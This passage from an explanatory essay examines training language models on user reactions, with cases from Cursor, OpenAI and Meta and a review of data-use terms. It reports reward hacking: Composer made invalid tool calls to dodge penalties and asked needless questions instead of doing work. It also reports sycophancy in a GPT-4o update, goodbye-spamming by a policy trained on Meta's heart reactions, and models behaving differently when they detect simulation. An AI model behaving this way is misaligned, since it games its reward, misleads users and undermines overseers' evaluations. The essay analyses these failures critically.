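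Penalizing bad examples makes a trait grow faster but is not essential. In an early version of their experiment, Williams and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on the highest-rated conversations and got similar results, so discarding bad examples instead of training against them would not have solved the problem. DPO trains on pairs of responses and reinforces what distinguishes the preferred one. If the newer model's answers are slightly more optimistic than the initial model's and otherwise much the same, each pair mainly teaches optimism. Supervised training teaches the model to copy the whole answer, and the trait may be only a small part of it.

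The growth of political bias without any reward doesn't fit this pattern. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports the same trend in GPT-2, which became more right-leaning with each cycle despite three attempts to prevent it. The difference may be because Roe and colleagues planted traits that the initial model mostly lacked, so every restart pulled the next model back towards ordinary answers, whereas the news models already leaned right at the start. Neither team tested this explanation.

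Restarting may also not be a complete safeguard. The restarted DPO experiment had no step that selected the most optimistic of several new answers. A judge that selects answers this way can pass a trait on through the data, even if the weights are reset each round. Google's ReST-EM restarted in every round, but its filter for correct solutions kept raising accuracy on competition mathematics. A judge that selected flattering answers could make flattery more common in the same way.

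Restarting also cannot remove a trait that the initial model already has. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in the first stage of training and in supervised fine-tuning, not in preference training. If so, a developer who restarts before every round of preference training returns to a model that is already sycophantic, and a judge that rewards sycophancy can increase it again.

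## Reports from companies that train on user interactions

Most of the experiments on repeated retraining used simulated users or assumed preferences. Cursor, OpenAI and Meta have each described training a model on real users' reactions. Each account covers one product, the company decided what to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the work. Meta describes its judge in detail, while Cursor and OpenAI disclose almost nothing about theirs.

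### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with AI features, including Composer, an agent that edits a user's code and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company retrains Composer on its users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle has four steps:

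1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. If the tests show no significant decline, the new version goes to users.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that an update needs a large batch of interactions to make progress because the rewards are noisy, and that older data would raise the risk of reward over-optimization.

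Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The account omits the number of users, the starting rates, the margins of error and whether the changes are relative. If they are, a 10% rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would have fallen to about 9.7%. Some of that improvement could have come from the faster responses, since people may complain less when they wait less.

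Cursor also doesn't disclose how it decides that a follow-up message expresses dissatisfaction. It could use a language model, the obvious choice for so many messages, or simpler software. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. He declined to describe the reward signal used in Composer's training. The definition matters because two reasonable definitions of negative feedback gave rates of 17% and 36% for WildChat.

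According to the interview, Cursor still does most of its reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments, partly because it can run the same task there 16 or 128 times and compare the results. A real request produces only one attempt, and a low reward could mean either that Composer did poorly or that the task was hard. The model also has to be good before real users will give it any feedback. Cassano said that Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first, so the A/B results measure the effect of refining a model that already worked.

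### Learning when to stay silent

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, a smaller model that suggests the user's next edit. Tab's reward didn't need a judge, because users accept or reject each suggestion themselves. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

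0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the length of the suggestion and further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed if demand stayed the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the gain came from showing fewer suggestions that users would have rejected. That is useful in an editor, where unwanted suggestions interrupt the user, but a reader who saw only the acceptance rate would think the suggested code had improved much more than it did.

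### Two reward hacks in Composer

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded records with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the negative reward.

On hard tasks, most genuine attempts earned a negative reward, so training made them less likely, but it never made broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

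The other hack came from a part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. A bad edit could lower the reward but a response with no edit could not, so Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky.

Tab's formula shows how this can happen. An edit with a 10% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.15, so doing nothing would score better. Cursor wanted Tab to make no suggestion in such cases, but Composer's users had asked for work, which unnecessary questions delay. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never penalized asking too many questions. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, though it hasn't published the new one.

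### Whether real users make hacking easier to catch

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score, and nothing contradicts it. Real users want their work done and will react badly if the model exploits the reward instead. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

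That condition is the weak point, because both hacks arose where the reward did not capture what users wanted. Real users were present each time, but their frustration had no effect on training because Cursor threw away the records of broken calls and the reward for edits did not cover responses without edits. Cursor caught the second hack by monitoring how often Composer edited code, which a developer could also do in a simulation. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the first hack.

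Cassano said that models can sometimes tell that they are in a simulated environment and use tricks there that they don't use with real users. Training on live interactions removes that problem. Programmers are also unusually good at checking an AI's work because they can run the code, and Cursor can see whether they keep it. People who ask for personal advice have no equivalent test, and in the simulated-user experiments the model learned to do harm from the users' approval.

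The five-hour cycle lets Cursor correct a mistake quickly, but it also allows up to 33 updates a week. As described, the tests check for a significant decline from one version to the next. If a quality fell by 0.2% with each update, every version could pass the tests, yet the quality would be 6% lower after a week. Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would reveal this decline.

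### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings probably amplified the shift, since they sometimes favor agreeable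 responses.

Adding a new signal can weaken an old one just by taking a share of the weight. For example, the primary signal might score an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary signal scores honesty higher than flattery in every row, but the combined reward scores flattery higher when the weight is above one third. These scores are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its weights or describe its primary signal.

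OpenAI also didn't say whether a model did the judging. It almost certainly trained a reward model to predict the ratings, because during reinforcement learning the policy writes new responses that no user has rated. OpenAI also didn't report a version of the update trained without the ratings. The claim that they contributed is therefore a plausible diagnosis by people who had seen the internal data, and outsiders can't tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

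### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process did not yet include their work.

In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two responses and patterns of use. If users rate flattery highly in the training data, they will also rate it highly in the test. An A/B test that uses the same signal as the reward can therefore confirm that training raised the signal, but not reveal that the signal was a poor measure of quality.

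The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they mostly worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favorable numbers instead of the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
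- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release

These changes mostly concern how the company checks a finished model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the days after the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in training and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI did not say in either statement that it would stop training on thumbs ratings, which it still described as often useful.

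### Meta's model for predicting heart reactions

Long-term satisfaction is hard to train on because it takes time to appear and has many causes. Meta instead used heart reactions to responses from its Meta AI chatbot, hoping they would be a good proxy. Users add a heart by pressing and holding a response, and they do this for about one response in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. When the share of responses with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of being active that week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. This is only a correlation, since people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

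Meta trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a user would give a response a heart. The training set had a million responses, 100,000 of which had hearts. Meta treated the rest as negative examples, although most users who give no feedback may be satisfied. Given one response with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. It also predicted how the share of responses that got hearts would change across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95.

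The researchers then trained a Llama 3 policy with 70 billion parameters, much larger than the policies in most published experiments. The policy wrote four responses to each request, three reward models scored them for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and the policy was trained on the highest-scoring one. The researchers compared three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three. Each version then answered at least a million requests from real users.

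| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrong refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Hearts rose by 28% with the higher weight, or 280 more per million responses. The 9.7% gain with the lower weight is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The live test shows that training on predicted user reactions can change how real users react, which tests with model judges can't establish. But more than 99.8% of responses still got no heart, and the paper doesn't report whether users of the new versions stayed longer or got better answers.

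### What the hearts cost

The paper's introduction says that the policies kept their helpfulness and safety, but the average helpfulness score fell by 16% with the higher weight. The percentage means little, but by the Bradley–Terry formula, the 0.25-point drop in the judge's score predicts that people would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. Safety violations also rose slightly.

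Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original and tended to close conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one as they leave. Adding a farewell doesn't make users happier, because the farewell and the heart both result from the user already being happy. The high-weight policy repeated goodbyes most often when a user's message was unclear or contained no clear instruction.

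The judge seems to have predicted hearts fairly well, so the side effects were not obviously due to poor predictions. The average predicted score on a fixed set of requests rose by 18% with the lower weight and 33% with the higher one, both within the margins of error for the increases in real hearts. The problem was that hearts measure something narrower than the quality of an answer. Meta found that its judge was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones and concluded that the judge was probably useful only for tone and style. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

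The judge also gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta left those examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to offset them. For the repeated farewells, the researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the response also scores high for helpfulness. With a plain weighted sum, a very warm response can make up for being less useful, and a minimum helpfulness score would prevent that.

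### The people who read conversations

If users enjoy flattery, a model trained to predict their reactions will score it highly, but paid reviewers can apply a different standard. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticize the replies. According to the documents, the contractors try to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it from presenting itself as human-like. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

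These ratings reflect the company's instructions, so they are useful against a fault that users reward. But contractors can read only a tiny part of the log. At thirty seconds a message, 500 people working eight-hour days would read about one in 5,200 of the messages ChatGPT received in mid-2025.

Cox's account doesn't describe how OpenAI picks those messages. This matters because if a model chose only conversations it rated as doubtful, reviewers would rarely see the errors it had missed. Adding a random sample would expose some of them. It is also unclear whether the contractors' ratings are used to train the policy directly, train a reward model or check one.

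Human review reduces users' privacy. OpenAI's contractors don't see usernames, and the company says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what personal information its contractors see, although those who work on personalization may see some. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the European Union's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must tell users. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading their chats.

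OpenAI states in its help pages that authorized staff and outside service providers may read content to improve its models unless the user has opted out.

### What the terms allow

A judge can select only from conversations that the company may use for training. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes the main rules for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) and its commercial counterpart describe those for Claude.

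| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | May train on chats unless the user turns the setting off | May train on chats if the user's setting allows it |
| Business accounts and developer access | No training by default | No training by default |
| Private modes | No training on temporary chats | No training on incognito chats |
| Rated responses | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
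| Exceptions to an opt-out | Sessions in special-access security programs | Conversations flagged for safety review |

Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out consent, although the company's wording makes its system sound opt-in. Anthropic previously used chats for training only if the user had switched the setting on. It may now use them unless the user switches the setting off. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, existing users had to make a choice by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude. The company keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not.

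In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, but the opt-out doesn't affect earlier ones. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for extra material from the user's coding environment, and the main opt-out doesn't change that setting.

Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train on prompts, code and the user's actions in the editor unless the Privacy Mode setting is on.

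### Whose interactions a judge can select

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms reveal how many people opt out, but the effect on selection depends on how the company chooses its data. Suppose users hold a million conversations, a fifth of them with people who have opted out, and users in both groups rate 1% of their conversations. The company may then use

- 800,000 conversations with people who allow training
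- 2,000 rated conversations with people who opted out

If a judge scores this whole pool, people who opted out account for only 0.25% of the conversations it scores. If the company trains only on rated conversations, they account for 2,000 of 10,000, or their full 20%. Model-judged selection can therefore represent these people much worse than thumbs ratings, even though it uses far more data. In practice, they may rate less often than other users, especially if they know that a rating shares the conversation.

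The opted-out conversations that enter the pool also differ from the rest, because a user reacted to each one. People who opt out may discuss more sensitive matters. Weighting can't make up for kinds of conversation that never enter the pool.

Business exemptions probably remove more of the professional work from the training data. In the lease example, a tenant's chat on a free account can enter training, but a law firm's question about the same clause, asked on a business account, normally can't. The lawyer would be more likely to catch a wrong notice period and correct it. The next model may serve both, but it will have learned mostly from the reactions of people like the tenant.

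Some business data are still used for training. OpenAI lets organizations share feedback or usage data through developer access, and Anthropic has a Development Partner Program for companies that volunteer. Anthropic can also train on a conversation in its business products if a user gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although administrators of team and enterprise plans can turn ratings off. These records are a small, self-selected sample of professional use and may not represent the companies that don't share.

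The same limit applies to Cursor's live training. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, Privacy Mode is on by default for team members, and administrators can prevent them from turning it off. Composer's rewards therefore probably come mainly from people with individual accounts. These users may work on smaller projects than company programmers, and the edits they keep may not have to pass a colleague's review.

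Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out of training, including to train models for its Safeguards team. OpenAI makes a similar exception for sessions in its Daybreak security program, to strengthen its protections against cyberattacks. Opt-outs therefore leave a smaller gap in the data for safety systems, but only for misuse that the company's checks already flag or that occurs in Daybreak sessions.

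Privacy measures can also limit which methods a company uses. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company separates chats from the user's identity before using them. This protects users, but it would make it harder to infer personas from each person's past messages, as Jin and colleagues did, or to ask the tenant, weeks later, whether her landlord had accepted the notice.
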